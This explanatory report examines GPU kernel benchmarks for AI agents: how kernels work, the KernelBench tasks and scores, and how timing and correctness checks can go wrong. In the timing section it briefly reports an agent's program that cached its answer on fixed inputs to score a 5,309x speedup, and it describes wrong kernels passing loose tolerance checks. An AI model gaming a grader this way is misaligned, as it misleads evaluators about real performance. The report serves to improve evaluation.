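# GPU kernel benchmarks as evidence of AI agents' skill at training systems engineering

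## What is a GPU kernel, and why test AI agents on writing one?

A GPU kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and carries out one operation of a larger computation, or several operations fused together. In a neural network, the operation might be a matrix multiplication, a normalization, or the attention step of a language model. Training or running a large model involves launching kernels repeatedly, so their speed greatly affects how long the work takes and what it costs. Since 2025, several benchmarks have tested AI agents on writing faster kernels. An agent here is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it compile, test, measure and revise its code. The usual score is speedup, the running time of a reference program divided by that of the agent's program.

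People also read these scores as evidence of skill at training systems engineering, which means making a large training run fast, correct and stable across many GPUs. Engineers first have to split the work. Google's *Scale JAX training across multiple GPUs* lists the main ways: data parallelism, where every GPU runs the same model on a different slice of the data, and tensor and pipeline parallelism, which divide the model itself. The GPUs must then exchange results through joint operations called collectives, ideally while they keep computing. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* describes the task as balancing computation, communication and memory, where engineers can often reduce the demand on one by using more of another. Engineers also have to save the run's state so that when hardware fails or the numbers diverge, they can find the fault and restart. Few public tests give agents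 work like this. Kernel benchmarks test a lower-level part of it, how fast each GPU completes its share of the computation.

### How a GPU runs a kernel

A program that uses a GPU starts on the CPU, the computer's main processor, which launches kernels on the GPU. Each launch starts many threads, often millions, that all run the same code. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* explains this for CUDA, the company's platform for programming its GPUs. Each thread uses its position among the others to work out which data to handle. To add two lists of a million numbers, a kernel might use a million threads, each adding one pair.

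Threads are grouped into blocks, and the hardware places each block on one of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), where it normally stays until it finishes. Threads in the same block can therefore exchange data and wait for each other, but threads in different blocks mostly cannot, because the GPU may run the blocks in any order. This restriction also allows the same kernel to run on a GPU with a handful of SMs or with hundreds. Within a block, threads run in groups of 32 called warps. If half the threads in a warp take one branch of an "if" and half take the other, half of them sit idle while each branch runs.

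A small mismatch between a kernel and the hardware can slow it down considerably. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives an example on an A100, a GPU with 108 SMs. A matrix multiplication that divides into exactly 108 blocks occupies every SM once. Widening one matrix from 1,536 to 1,544 columns raises the count to 117. The nine leftover blocks then run by themselves for nearly as long as the first 108 took, so the running time roughly doubles.

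Most of the skill in writing a kernel, though, is in managing memory. Each thread has registers, the fastest storage on the chip, which no other thread can read. Modular's *gpu memory* puts the total at 256 KB per SM on an H100, the GPU that many of the benchmarks use. Shared memory is also inside the SM, and all threads of a block can access it. MLC's *GPU Execution Model* gives up to 228 KB of it per SM on the newer B200. All other data is held in main GPU memory, which every SM can access. NVIDIA lists 80 GB of it on the H100, with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, but the arithmetic units can process data far faster than that. Kernels also have to limit their use of registers, because the more each thread uses, the fewer threads fit on an SM, and the GPU relies on having other threads to switch to while some wait for data.

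A GPU also has two kinds of arithmetic units. Tensor cores multiply small blocks of matrices, for example 4 by 4, and ordinary cores handle work that can't be put in that form, such as adding two arrays element by element. On an H100, the tensor cores perform about seven times as many 16-bit operations per second as the ordinary cores, so a fast matrix multiplication has to use them.

Finally, every kernel launch adds a small, fixed overhead, which can dominate the measured time of a very short task and hide the difference between a good kernel and a naive one. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's revision of the widely used KernelBench benchmark, reports that dozens of the original tasks finished within microseconds on an H100. The lab enlarged the tasks, and the running time of one rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

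### Tiling and fusion

For example, a single layer of a neural network might multiply two 4096 by 4096 matrices, A and B, add a bias (one number for each column of the result), and apply a ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. The numbers are in BF16, a 16-bit format, so each takes up two bytes.

Each of the 16.8 million entries in the product combines one row of A with one column of B. A kernel that fetched both from main memory again for every entry would move about 275 GB. At 3.35 terabytes per second, moving that data alone would take 82 milliseconds. Nearly all of those fetches would be repeats, since 4,096 different entries use the same row.

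Tiling removes most of the repetition. The kernel cuts the output into tiles, say 128 by 128, and gives each tile to one thread block. The block loads a small piece of A and a small piece of B into on-chip memory, multiplies them, adds the result to a running total, and repeats this with the next pair of pieces until it has covered the full rows of A and columns of B. It now uses each value it loads for 128 entries instead of one, so memory traffic falls 128-fold, to about 2.1 GB, which takes 0.64 milliseconds to transfer. Larger tiles would reduce traffic further, but they leave fewer blocks to spread over the SMs, and their running totals take up more on-chip storage.

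The order in which a kernel computes the tiles also matters, because a cache shared by all SMs can serve many of the remaining repeat loads if neighbouring tiles run at around the same time. Triton's tutorial *Matrix Multiplication* gives an example with matrices of 9 by 9 blocks. A kernel that works along the rows must load 90 input blocks to finish the first nine output blocks, but only 54 if it works in compact groups. On an A100, this change can raise throughput from 220 to 245 TFLOP/s (trillions of arithmetic operations per second) without changing the arithmetic.

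If the bias and the ReLU each have their own kernel, the multiplication writes its 33.5 MB result to main memory, the bias kernel reads it back and writes it out again, and the ReLU kernel does the same. Each extra pass does little arithmetic but moves 67 MB, which takes at least 0.02 milliseconds at full bandwidth, plus the time to launch the kernel. A fused kernel adds the bias and applies the ReLU while the totals for each tile are still on the chip, then writes the finished values once. The Triton tutorial fuses a variant of ReLU this way, and NVIDIA's *Fusing Epilog Operations with Matrix Multiplication Using nvmath-python* describes multiplication, bias and ReLU as a single operation in cuBLAS, the company's library of matrix routines. AMD's *Optimizing GEMM + Activation on CDNA4 with TLX* addresses the same problem for the gated activations of recent language models, where a separate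 kernel typically reloads the product from memory just to apply the gate.

Programmers write most such kernels in CUDA or Triton. CUDA code, usually C++, specifies what each thread does, giving the programmer control over nearly everything described above. Triton is embedded in Python, and its tile-based abstractions simplify memory management and parallelization, according to *KernelBench-Verified* (2026). The programmer describes what one block does to whole tiles, and the compiler distributes the work over threads. This convenience can reduce speed. The Triton tutorial describes its short kernel as on par with cuBLAS, but its measurements for 4096 by 4096 matrices show 195 TFLOP/s for Triton and 221 for cuBLAS. NVIDIA has since added a tile-based model to CUDA, but says some algorithms still need control of individual threads.

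### The speed-of-light bound

A speedup depends on how slow the reference program was. To know how much room remains, engineers compare a kernel with the shortest time the hardware allows, which they call the speed-of-light bound. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from NVIDIA, compute it as

$$T_{\text{SOL}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

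The formula uses the larger of the two times rather than their sum because a GPU can fetch data for some threads while it computes for others. In the best case, the shorter job runs entirely during the longer one.

The Stanford lab works this out for the multiplication above, without the bias and ReLU, on an H100. Each of the 4096² entries takes 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, for a total of 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations. At a peak of 990 TFLOP/s, they take 0.138 milliseconds. Reading A and B once and writing the result once moves 3 × 4096² × 2 bytes, which the lab gives as about 96 MB (counting 1,048,576 bytes per MB). At 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes about 0.029 milliseconds. The bound is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds, and the lab warns that something is wrong if a kernel appears to run faster than that.

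NVIDIA's product page for the H100 advertises a peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s in BF16, but that number applies only to matrices with a particular pattern of zeros. The peak for ordinary dense matrices is half as high. Anyone who used the advertised number would get a bound of 0.069 milliseconds, but a kernel that does the full dense computation in BF16 needs at least twice that long.

The same figures show what an optimizer should work on. An H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. The 4096 by 4096 multiplication does about 1,365 operations per byte, so its speed is limited by arithmetic, and the optimizer should keep the tensor cores busy. A ReLU does only 0.25 operations per byte, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, so its speed is limited by memory and faster arithmetic would not help. The only real gain comes from moving less data,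 usually by fusing the ReLU with a neighbouring operation. Square BF16 multiplications go from memory-limited to arithmetic-limited at a width of roughly 890.

The two extra passes for bias and ReLU add about 0.04 milliseconds to the multiplication's 0.138. Fusion alone could therefore yield a speedup of about 1.3 over three separate kernels that each ran at the hardware limit, even if the multiplication got no faster. The same fused kernel would score 1.0 against a reference that had already fused the three operations.

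Even good kernels fall short of the bound, because it assumes perfect use of the tensor cores, no launch overhead and no repeat loads. The 245 TFLOP/s in the Triton tutorial, for example, is 79% of the A100's peak. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) points out that the bound is also only as accurate as its assumptions. An estimate that ignores the limited size of on-chip memory can give a time that no kernel can reach. If the estimate assumes 32-bit arithmetic, a kernel may beat it by computing in 16 or 8 bits, and whether that counts as cheating depends on the rules of the task. The tool behind SOL-ExecBench uses the shapes of the matrices but not their contents, so it can also miss a legitimate shortcut, for instance when much of the data repeats. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a time below the bound as a reason to inspect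 both the kernel and the bound.

### Why evaluators chose kernels

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do autonomously, makes the safety argument most plainly in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*. AI that automates AI research could improve itself recursively, and development might then move faster than society can adapt. Writing fast kernels is one bottleneck in that research. Faster kernels also let a company train a larger model on the computers it already has, as METR says the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 recently demonstrated. On this view, an agent that writes good kernels is an early sign of AI speeding up its own development.

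Kernel benchmarks are stronger evidence of an agent's skill at training systems engineering when kernels take up more of the time in a training step. If kernels take 60% of that time and an agent makes all of them twice as fast, the whole step runs only about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 40%, which may include waiting for other GPUs, takes as long as before.

The commercial reason for testing agents on kernels doesn't depend on such a forecast. Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) argue in a survey, *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, that the quality of kernels often determines an AI system's throughput and cost more than the peak performance of its hardware does. By METR's rough estimate, optimized kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. Human experts also take a long time to write them. In *KernelBench*, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues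 (2025) give the example of FlashAttention, a kernel for the attention step in the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. FlashAttention arrived in 2022, five years after the Transformer, and adapting it to the H100's generation of NVIDIA chips took two years from their release. Demand for kernels also keeps growing. For SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues extracted 7,400 separate computations from 124 models, and they doubt that manual optimization can keep up indefinitely.

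Kernels also suit automatic grading, which is rare for engineering work this difficult. KernelBench gives the model a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard Python library for neural networks. The grader runs the reference and the new kernel on the same random inputs, checks that their outputs agree, and times both. Nobody has to write a sample solution or judge the style of the code, and the test can be repeated on new hardware. The grade is reliable only if the inputs are good enough to expose errors and the timing is accurate.

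Testing agents on kernel writing also requires only one GPU. A laboratory, a university group or a hobbyist can rent an H100 by the hour, whereas a realistic test of cluster engineering would occupy many machines that could otherwise be used for training. METR ran all its tasks on a single H100, which makes the benchmark accessible to researchers, but it acknowledges that frontier applications also involve communication between GPUs. Its tasks also covered only running a model, without the backward pass that training requires.

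## What does KernelBench ask for, and what did its first results show?

Researchers at Stanford and Princeton published KernelBench in February 2025, and METR, Meta and others have since built on it. It has 250 scored tasks. Each is a short Python file containing a PyTorch module called `Model`, whose `forward` function does the computation, and two helper functions that generate the inputs and starting parameters. The language model has to return a second module, `ModelNew`, that produces the same outputs from the same inputs in less time.

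Ouyang and colleagues illustrate the format with a task that adds two vectors of 128 numbers. The reference `forward` function is a single line, `a + b`. The replacement contains the source code of a CUDA kernel as a string. PyTorch compiles the kernel when the program runs, and the replacement's `forward` function calls it.

The language model can replace any part of the module. It can write one kernel for all of it, or speed up a single operation and leave the rest to PyTorch. The rules allow any programming language, although the main experiments asked for CUDA. The tasks use 32-bit numbers, but a kernel may compute in lower precision if its results stay close enough to the reference.

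"Close enough" means within a tolerance of 0.01 on five sets of random inputs. If the new module passes, the grader runs each module 100 times after a short warm-up and compares the mean running times. To check whether five inputs were enough, Ouyang and colleagues re-tested 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each and got the same verdicts. The 50 kernels that had passed on five inputs passed on all 100, and the 19 that had returned wrong values failed every time. But the inputs all came from the same random distribution, a weakness that *KernelBench-Verified* later addressed.

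### The levels

Level 1 has 100 tasks, each a single operation such as a matrix multiplication, convolution or activation function. One task multiplies a 256 by 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 by 256 matrix. PyTorch already runs much of this work through expert-tuned libraries such as cuBLAS, so there is often little room for a new kernel to improve on it.

Level 2 has 100 sequences of three to six operations, which can run faster if they are fused into fewer kernels. Ouyang and colleagues built the sequences with a script that picked one main operation at random and added two to five others, so they need not resemble anything in a real network. One task multiplies two matrices, divides the product by 2, sums each row and scales the sums. Adding up the weights before multiplying would replace the matrix multiplication with a far smaller computation. In other sequences, the operations cancelled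 each other out, and the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later repaired them.

Level 3 has 50 full architectures or substantial parts of them, such as the image-recognition network AlexNet. Here the model also has to work out which of many operations are worth a custom kernel. According to METR, most of the architectures date from the mid-2010s.

KernelBench also has 20 Level 4 tasks, based on language models from 2019 to 2022 in Hugging Face's software library. Their reference code only loads a model from the library, so an agent would have to read the library's source code to find out what the model computes, and then change that code. That is closer to an engineer's work in an existing codebase than anything in the other levels. Ouyang and colleagues called these tasks aspirational and did not evaluate any models on them, and METR skipped them too.

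### Scoring with fast_p

One model may write a handful of very fast kernels and fail everywhere else, while another writes many kernels that are correct but slow. To compare them, Ouyang and colleagues introduced fast_p, the share of tasks for which the kernel is correct and has a speedup greater than p:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \land \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

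N is the number of tasks, and the term inside the sum is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. When p is 0, the score is the share of kernels that are correct, and when p is 1, it is the share that are both correct and faster than the baseline.

Suppose a model attempts five tasks, with these results:

| Task | Result | Speedup | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.5 | fast_0 |
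| B | correct | 1.2 | fast_0, fast_1 |
| C | correct | 3.0 | fast_0, fast_1, fast_2 |
| D | wrong output | 4.0 | nothing |
| E | does not compile | none | nothing |

Its fast_0 is 60%, fast_1 is 40% and fast_2 is 20%. The kernel for task D gets no credit for its speed, because a fast kernel is useless if its output is wrong. But fast_p also doesn't measure how far a speedup exceeds p, so if task C's speedup were 30 instead of 3, none of the three scores would change.

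An average speedup would reflect that difference, but there are many ways to calculate one. Ouyang and colleagues compare nine alternative scores in an appendix. The simplest is the arithmetic mean over the correct kernels, which is 1.57 in this example. A single large value can easily dominate this mean. If the speedup on task C were 30, it would rise to 10.6.

The geometric mean multiplies the speedups and takes the root, so that a kernel twice as fast and one half as fast average out to 1.0. Over the three correct kernels, it is

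$$(0.5 \times 1.2 \times 3.0)^{1/3} \approx 1.22$$

This average leaves out failures, so a model can raise it by failing on difficult tasks. If the slow kernel for task A had not compiled, the mean over correct kernels would have risen to 1.90.

A further option is to include all five tasks but count every failure or slowdown as 1.0:

$$(1.0 \times 1.2 \times 3.0 \times 1.0 \times 1.0)^{1/5} \approx 1.29$$

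METR scores kernels this way, substituting the reference code whenever every attempt is slower. This suits a user who can keep the original program when the new one is no better, but the score can never fall below 1.0, even for a model that fails every task. Multiplying the mean over correct kernels by the share that are correct gives 0.73 for the same five results. Depending on the average used, the same model either speeds up code by more than half or slows it down by about a quarter.

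The choice also affected the published results. On Level 3, Llama 3.1 405B had the highest geometric mean speedup over correct kernels, at 0.94, but it had solved only two of the 50 tasks. OpenAI's o1 solved 28 and averaged 0.78. Outliers can also pull an arithmetic mean far upward. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an arithmetic mean speedup of 22.2 for its Level 2 kernels on an A100, but a geometric mean of only 2.7. Just 39% of the tasks had a speedup above 2.

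### The results of February 2025

The first experiments gave seven models one attempt at each task, with a simple worked example in the prompt and no chance to run the code. Ouyang and colleagues timed the kernels on an NVIDIA L40S GPU. The main baseline was PyTorch's default eager mode, which runs one operation at a time. The table shows the share of kernels that were correct (fast_0) and the share that were also faster than eager mode (fast_1) for three of the models.

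| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% / 4% | 9% / 5% | 14% / 0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 55% / 10% | 56% / 24% | 56% / 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67% / 12% | 62% / 36% | 8% / 2% |

R1 had the best total, with faster kernels on 49 of the 250 tasks, or just under 20%. The Level 3 percentages are based on few tasks, so R1's 2% represents a single architecture.

Many kernels never produced an output. The paper separates execution failures, such as compiler errors, crashes and illegal memory accesses, from kernels that ran but returned the wrong values or the wrong shape. The two reasoning models, o1 and R1, failed on fewer than 55% of tasks, compared with more than 70% for the others, and nearly all of that difference came from fewer execution failures. All the models had similar difficulty producing the right output once the code ran. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that a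 shortage of examples was partly to blame, since CUDA made up only 0.073% of The Stack, a popular collection of training code.

Models have since become much better at writing correct kernels. In tests from May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct kernel for 96 to 99% of tasks at each level when given five attempts per task, according to *KernelBench-Verified*.

In 2025, even the correct kernels were mostly slow, especially compared with tuned libraries. In the per-task results that Ouyang and colleagues list, the best correct kernel from any model was slower than PyTorch on about 60 of the 100 single operations. For square matrix multiplication, the best speedup was 0.16, which means the kernel took about six times as long as PyTorch. One transposed convolution took nearly 100 times as long. The researchers found no kernel that successfully used tensor cores, which fast matrix multiplication requires.

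Fusing operations didn't always make up for slow matrix multiplication. One Level 2 task multiplies matrices, applies a ReLU and divides the result. R1 put all three operations into one kernel, as an expert might, but its speedup was only 0.18. Its multiplication was so much slower than the library's that the saved memory traffic hardly mattered. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, left the multiplication to the library and fused only the other two operations.

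The largest gain came from an inefficient reference program. One Level 1 task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal. The PyTorch code builds the full diagonal matrix, zeros included, and runs an ordinary multiplication. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a kernel that scales each row by the matching diagonal entry, which ran about 13 times as fast as the PyTorch code. The saving is real and takes some understanding of the mathematics to spot, but a programmer could get most of it by rewriting one line of PyTorch, without writing a kernel.

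The results also depended on the baseline. On Level 1, R1 beat PyTorch eager on 12% of tasks but torch.compile on 38%. Normally torch.compile is the faster of the two, but it adds a small overhead to each run, and many of the original Level 1 tasks were so short that this overhead made it slower than eager mode.

### More attempts and feedback

A single attempt without tools is weak evidence of what a model can do in practice, where it could try again. Ouyang and colleagues therefore drew 100 samples per task from DeepSeek V3 and counted a task as solved if at least one kernel was correct and faster than PyTorch eager. The share of Level 2 tasks solved (fast_1) rose from 4% with one sample to 37% with 100. But V3 never wrote a correct kernel for 34 convolution variants in Level 1, even with 100 attempts at each.

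The other approach was to let a model revise its code over ten turns. After each turn, it could see its previous kernel, any compiler errors, whether the output was correct and how long the kernel took. In some runs it also saw a profile, a breakdown of where the time went. This is close to the way later agents work. R1's fast_1 rose from 12% to 43% on Level 1, from 36% to 72% on Level 2 and from 2% to 18% on Level 3. (The paper's introduction gives 12% as the Level 3 starting point, but its tables give 2%.)

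On Level 2, R1 rose from 36% to 44% when it saw only its own earlier code, to 62% when it also saw the results of running the code, and to 72% when the profile was added. V3 gained almost nothing from the same information, apparently because it was less able to act on it, and ended between 5% and 7%. Ten independent samples got it to 14%.

For example, R1's first kernel for one 2D convolution took 9.1 milliseconds. Four of the next nine versions failed to compile, but the other five were correct, and the fastest, from the eighth turn, took 1.13 milliseconds. That was about eight times as fast as the first kernel and slightly faster than torch.compile, which took 1.34 milliseconds. PyTorch eager took only 0.47 milliseconds, so the task still counted as a failure for fast_1.

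Feedback helped R1 fix crashes much more than wrong outputs. Within ten turns, R1 produced a working kernel for more than 90% of the tasks on Levels 1 and 2, and almost all the remaining failures were wrong outputs. A compiler error usually points to a particular line, whereas an output mismatch only shows that there is an error somewhere. On one 3D convolution, all ten of R1's versions compiled but gave wrong values.

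Examples in the prompt had mixed effects. When Ouyang and colleagues showed o1 three examples of techniques such as tiling and fusion, it attempted more ambitious kernels but made more mistakes, and its fast_1 on Level 2 fell from 24% to 16%. Its matrix multiplications got faster, but a typical one still took 2.46 milliseconds, down from 3.39, compared with 0.40 for PyTorch.

### The same kernels on other GPUs

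A kernel may be faster than PyTorch on one GPU and slower on another. Ouyang and colleagues timed the single-attempt kernels on five more types of GPU, measuring PyTorch eager again on each. For the same R1 kernels, fast_1 on Level 2 was 36% on the L40S, 42% on the H100 and 47% on the A10G. Part of this variation may come from PyTorch, whose own kernels suit some GPUs better than others. Either way, scores from different GPUs are not directly comparable.

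Experts deal with this by writing kernels for a specific chip. KernelBench tested whether models could do the same by including the target GPU's specifications in the prompt. R1 then tried to use tensor-core instructions in about half of the Level 1 matrix multiplications, but most of those kernels failed to compile. Its Level 2 score on the H100 was 35% with the specifications and 42% without them.

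### Does a better score mean faster kernels in practice?

Ouyang and colleagues write that progress on KernelBench "directly translates to faster practical kernels". The tasks do use operations that real networks need, and many had no hand-written kernel when the benchmark appeared. Anyone who runs one of these computations with the same input sizes on the same kind of GPU could use a faster kernel immediately. The claim is weaker for workloads that differ from the test, and the benchmark's design allows many such differences.

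Every KernelBench task fixes the shapes of its inputs. Ouyang and colleagues chose this because they wanted fast specialized kernels that are easy to produce, and a kernel written for one shape can often beat a general one. METR considers fixed shapes realistic for some uses but not all. A training run usually repeats the same shapes for many steps, so the restriction matters little there. But a chatbot receives prompts of different lengths, and a kernel tuned for one length may be slow or produce wrong results for another.

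The reference programs are also easier to beat than production code because they are written in naive PyTorch. METR regards such code as representative of small research groups but not of large-scale applications, where engineers have already replaced the slow parts. A kernel twice as fast as the reference may be useless to a company that already has one three times as fast.

Even a kernel that is faster than the right baseline in isolation can be slower inside a full model. Zeng and colleagues found that an agent's version of a convolution layer from an image-recognition network was much faster in a standalone test but made the whole network slower. In the standalone test, each run had to fetch its input from main memory. Within the network, the previous layer had just produced that input, so it was still in the GPU's cache. The original kernel benefited from this too, and the new kernel's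 way of reading memory no longer gave it an advantage. Zeng and colleagues also warn that a kernel may read slightly past the end of its data. This can go unnoticed in a small test, where the neighbouring memory happens to be accessible, and then crash the full program.

Their results are also good evidence that agents can write kernels that are useful in practice. Their system looks for the slowest parts of a language model, generates replacements, and keeps only those that make the complete model faster. On an A100, it sped up all ten models they tried, by factors between 1.2 and 22 over PyTorch eager, though expert-written attention kernels remained ahead on some workloads. These results depended on testing kernels in the complete model, which KernelBench doesn't do.

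KernelBench's most serious gap for training is that it checks only the forward pass, in which a network turns inputs into outputs. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, typically involves about twice as much arithmetic. PyTorch can derive the backward pass for its own operations but not for a custom CUDA kernel, so an engineer would have to write the matching gradient code and make it fast before using a winning kernel in a training run. The backward pass often needs intermediate results that a fused kernel never writes to memory, so the fused version must either save them, which gives up some of its speedup, or recompute them.

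Finally, every KernelBench task runs on one GPU, where the kernel runs alone. In a large training run, communication may be using some of the SMs and memory bandwidth while the kernel runs, so the kernel that is fastest in KernelBench may not give the shortest training step.

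## How should a machine-written kernel be timed and checked?

A speedup depends on two timings and a correctness check, and a mistake in any of them can lead a benchmark to accept a broken kernel or reject a fast one. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) list ten measurement errors from their own tests on KernelBench. Each error led them to a confident but wrong conclusion until they found it, and two hid real results.

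### Timing a kernel on the GPU

A program that times a kernel with the CPU's clock has to synchronize, or wait for the GPU to finish, before it reads the clock a second time. The CPU only puts the kernel in a queue, so without synchronization the second reading may come before the GPU has even started. MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance* explains that even with synchronization, the result includes the time Python and CUDA take to launch the kernel. That time matters to a user waiting for an answer, but including it makes two kernels harder to compare.

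Most kernel benchmarks therefore use CUDA events. An event is a marker in a stream, which is a queue of work that the GPU processes in order. The GPU records when it reaches each marker, so the difference between an event before the kernel and one after it is the time that passed on the GPU. This can still include idle time, because the GPU may reach the first marker before the CPU has submitted the kernel.

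Menlo's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately* describes a kernel that took 103.9 microseconds when timed with events but 71.4 when timed with NVIDIA's profiler. Menlo solved this by first queuing a large, untimed matrix multiplication, which kept the GPU busy while the CPU submitted the kernel and the second marker. AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* describes another method, in which the launches are recorded once as a CUDA graph and then replayed, so that the CPU no longer has to issue each launch.

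A GPU can also run several streams at once. If a kernel does its real work on a second stream, the closing marker on the first may record its time before that work finishes, making the kernel look faster than it is. To prevent this, the SOL-ExecBench grader bans extra streams and makes the GPU finish any hidden work. Lin and colleagues accept that the ban also excludes some legitimate optimizations.

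### Warm-up, cache and clock speed

The first run of a program is often far slower than later runs. In one of Menlo's examples, a matrix operation took 2,776 microseconds the first time, mostly because the library had to load, and 22 microseconds the second time. Benchmarks therefore discard a few warm-up runs.

After the warm-up, the kernel's data may still be in the GPU's shared cache, so the next run can skip most of the trips to main memory and appear too fast. Before Menlo cleared the cache between runs, one of its kernels appeared to run faster than the highest speed Menlo had observed on the GPU. Lin and colleagues overwrite a 256 MB buffer before every timed run to push the old data out. Sul and Ré (2026) found in *ThunderKittens 2.0* that such clearing slows the measured kernel, and they rotate between several sets of inputs instead. Starting with an empty cache treats all kernels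 alike, but it isn't always realistic. In the image-recognition network that Zeng and colleagues tested, the previous layer had just left the data in the cache.

Changing the inputs also stops a program from reusing an old answer. In one experiment with *HPCAgent-Bench*, a benchmark of 722 optimization tasks for CPUs and GPUs, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept the inputs fixed. An agent's program stored its result and scored a speedup of 5,309×, compared with 20× on fresh inputs.

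The GPU's clock speed is harder to control, since it varies with temperature and power use. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026) reports a rise from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz within one session. If a grader timed all the old program's runs before the new one's, such a rise could look like a speedup of up to 1.8 times. The remedy is to alternate between the programs and vary which goes first. Pauses between runs can also distort the timings. Agarwal and colleagues once withdrew a real speedup because their timing loop had let the GPU idle between runs and its clock speed had dropped.

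Lin and colleagues lock their B200 GPUs to a clock speed of 1,500 MHz. This makes results easier to reproduce, but Menlo objects that users will run the kernel at higher clock speeds. NVIDIA's *Benchmarking Guidelines* recommend a tool that leaves out measurements taken while the GPU was slowing down to avoid overheating.

The values in the input matrices also affect a kernel's measured speed. Sul and Ré found that NVIDIA's CUTLASS kernels always beat theirs by 100 to 150 TFLOP/s when they used NVIDIA's profiler, because the profiler was rounding the inputs to whole numbers. Multiplying whole numbers switches fewer transistors, which saves power and lets the GPU keep a higher clock speed. Sul and Ré estimate that choices of this kind can change a result by up to 10% in total, so a speedup of 1.05 is weak evidence of a faster kernel if the two timings come from different set-ups.

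### How many runs, and which average?

There is no agreed protocol for timing and checking machine-written kernels. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for debugging kernels, follows KernelBench's convention for the tasks it takes from KernelBench. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) and *rl-triton* (2026) report medians, which a few slow runs hardly affect.

| Source | Warm-up runs | Timed runs | Reported time |
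|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench tasks in *CUDABeaver* | 3 | 100 | mean |
| *KernelBench-Verified* | 3 | 10 | mean |
| Lin and colleagues | 10 | 3 × 50 | mean |
| *Ask, Don't Equip* | 20 | 3 × 40 | median |
| *rl-triton* | 20 | 5 × 50 | lowest of five medians |
| Sul and Ré | 500 | 100 | mean of one unbroken series |

More runs reduce random error, but they don't remove the bias from choosing the fastest result. An agent may write 20 versions of a kernel and submit the one with the best time. If several are equally fast, the one with the luckiest measurement wins, and its recorded time is probably too low. The grader should therefore time the chosen kernel again. When Agarwal and colleagues did so, three claimed speedups did not hold up. Budanaz and colleagues cite a worse case, in which researchers re-timed programs from four benchmarks 30 times each and found that only 6.11% of those labelled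 as fast were significantly faster than the reference. HPCAgent-Bench now gives credit for a speedup only if it passes a statistical test, and otherwise counts it as 1.

Careful timing needn't take much GPU time. *KREX* (2026) measured a typical agent workload and found that startup and compilation took 81% of the time needed to test a kernel, while the timed runs took only 8.5%. Several agents can therefore share a GPU, as long as each has it to itself during the timed runs.

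### Why very short tasks mislead

Launch overhead can hide a gain in a kernel's speed. If launching any kernel takes 10 microseconds and an agent cuts the computation from 3 microseconds to 1, the measured time falls from 13 microseconds to 11, a speedup of only 1.18 instead of 3. Launch overhead can also exaggerate a gain. Replacing five tiny kernels with one saves four launches, which may produce a large speedup on a small input and almost none on a large one.

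This is why the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the microsecond tasks in *KernelBench v0.1*. It also shrank those that took more than 15 milliseconds, aiming for 1 to 15 milliseconds per task on Levels 1 and 2. The runtime of a sum rose from 0.015 to 5.41 milliseconds, and that of a square matrix multiplication from 0.347 to 3.81 milliseconds. The ReLU task rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, so an overhead of 10 microseconds is now about 0.1% of its total. Speedups from before and after the change are not comparable, even for tasks with the same name.

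### How close must the output be?

A grader can't demand identical outputs. Computers round after each addition, and a parallel kernel adds numbers in a different order from PyTorch. KernelBench therefore accepts an output value $y$ if it is close enough to the reference value $y_{\text{ref}}$:

$$|y - y_{\text{ref}}| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol} \times |y_{\text{ref}}|$$

The first term, atol, is a fixed allowance, and the second grows with the size of the correct value. The current version of KernelBench sets both atol and the second term's multiplier to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit numbers.

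*KernelBench-Verified* argues that an error limit of 0.0001 is too strict. By its estimate, rounding error grows with the square root of the number of terms, so a sum of a million 32-bit numbers may be off by 0.00012, and a chain of operations by 0.0006. It allows 0.001. Under the stricter limit, GPT-5.5 solved 83% of Level 1 tasks instead of 99%, but its average speedup was 1.25 instead of 0.90. The average was higher only because it excludes incorrect kernels, and the strict limit had rejected mostly slow ones.

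A fixed allowance can also be far too loose. One KernelBench task applies softmax, which turns each row of a matrix into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so a typical entry is about 0.0000025. That is about 4,000 times smaller than the 16-bit allowance, so an output of all zeros would pass. Agarwal and colleagues found that zeros pass on four of the first 60 Level 1 tasks in 16-bit precision, and on two in 32-bit. Longer rows make the entries smaller, so enlarging a softmax task to improve its timing weakens this check.

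Two wrong softmax kernels passed in the researchers' own experiments. One filled in only 0.3% of the output and had a speedup of 283x. The other applied softmax to pieces of 1,024 entries instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its speedup was a believable 1.74x, and for two days the researchers considered it their best result.

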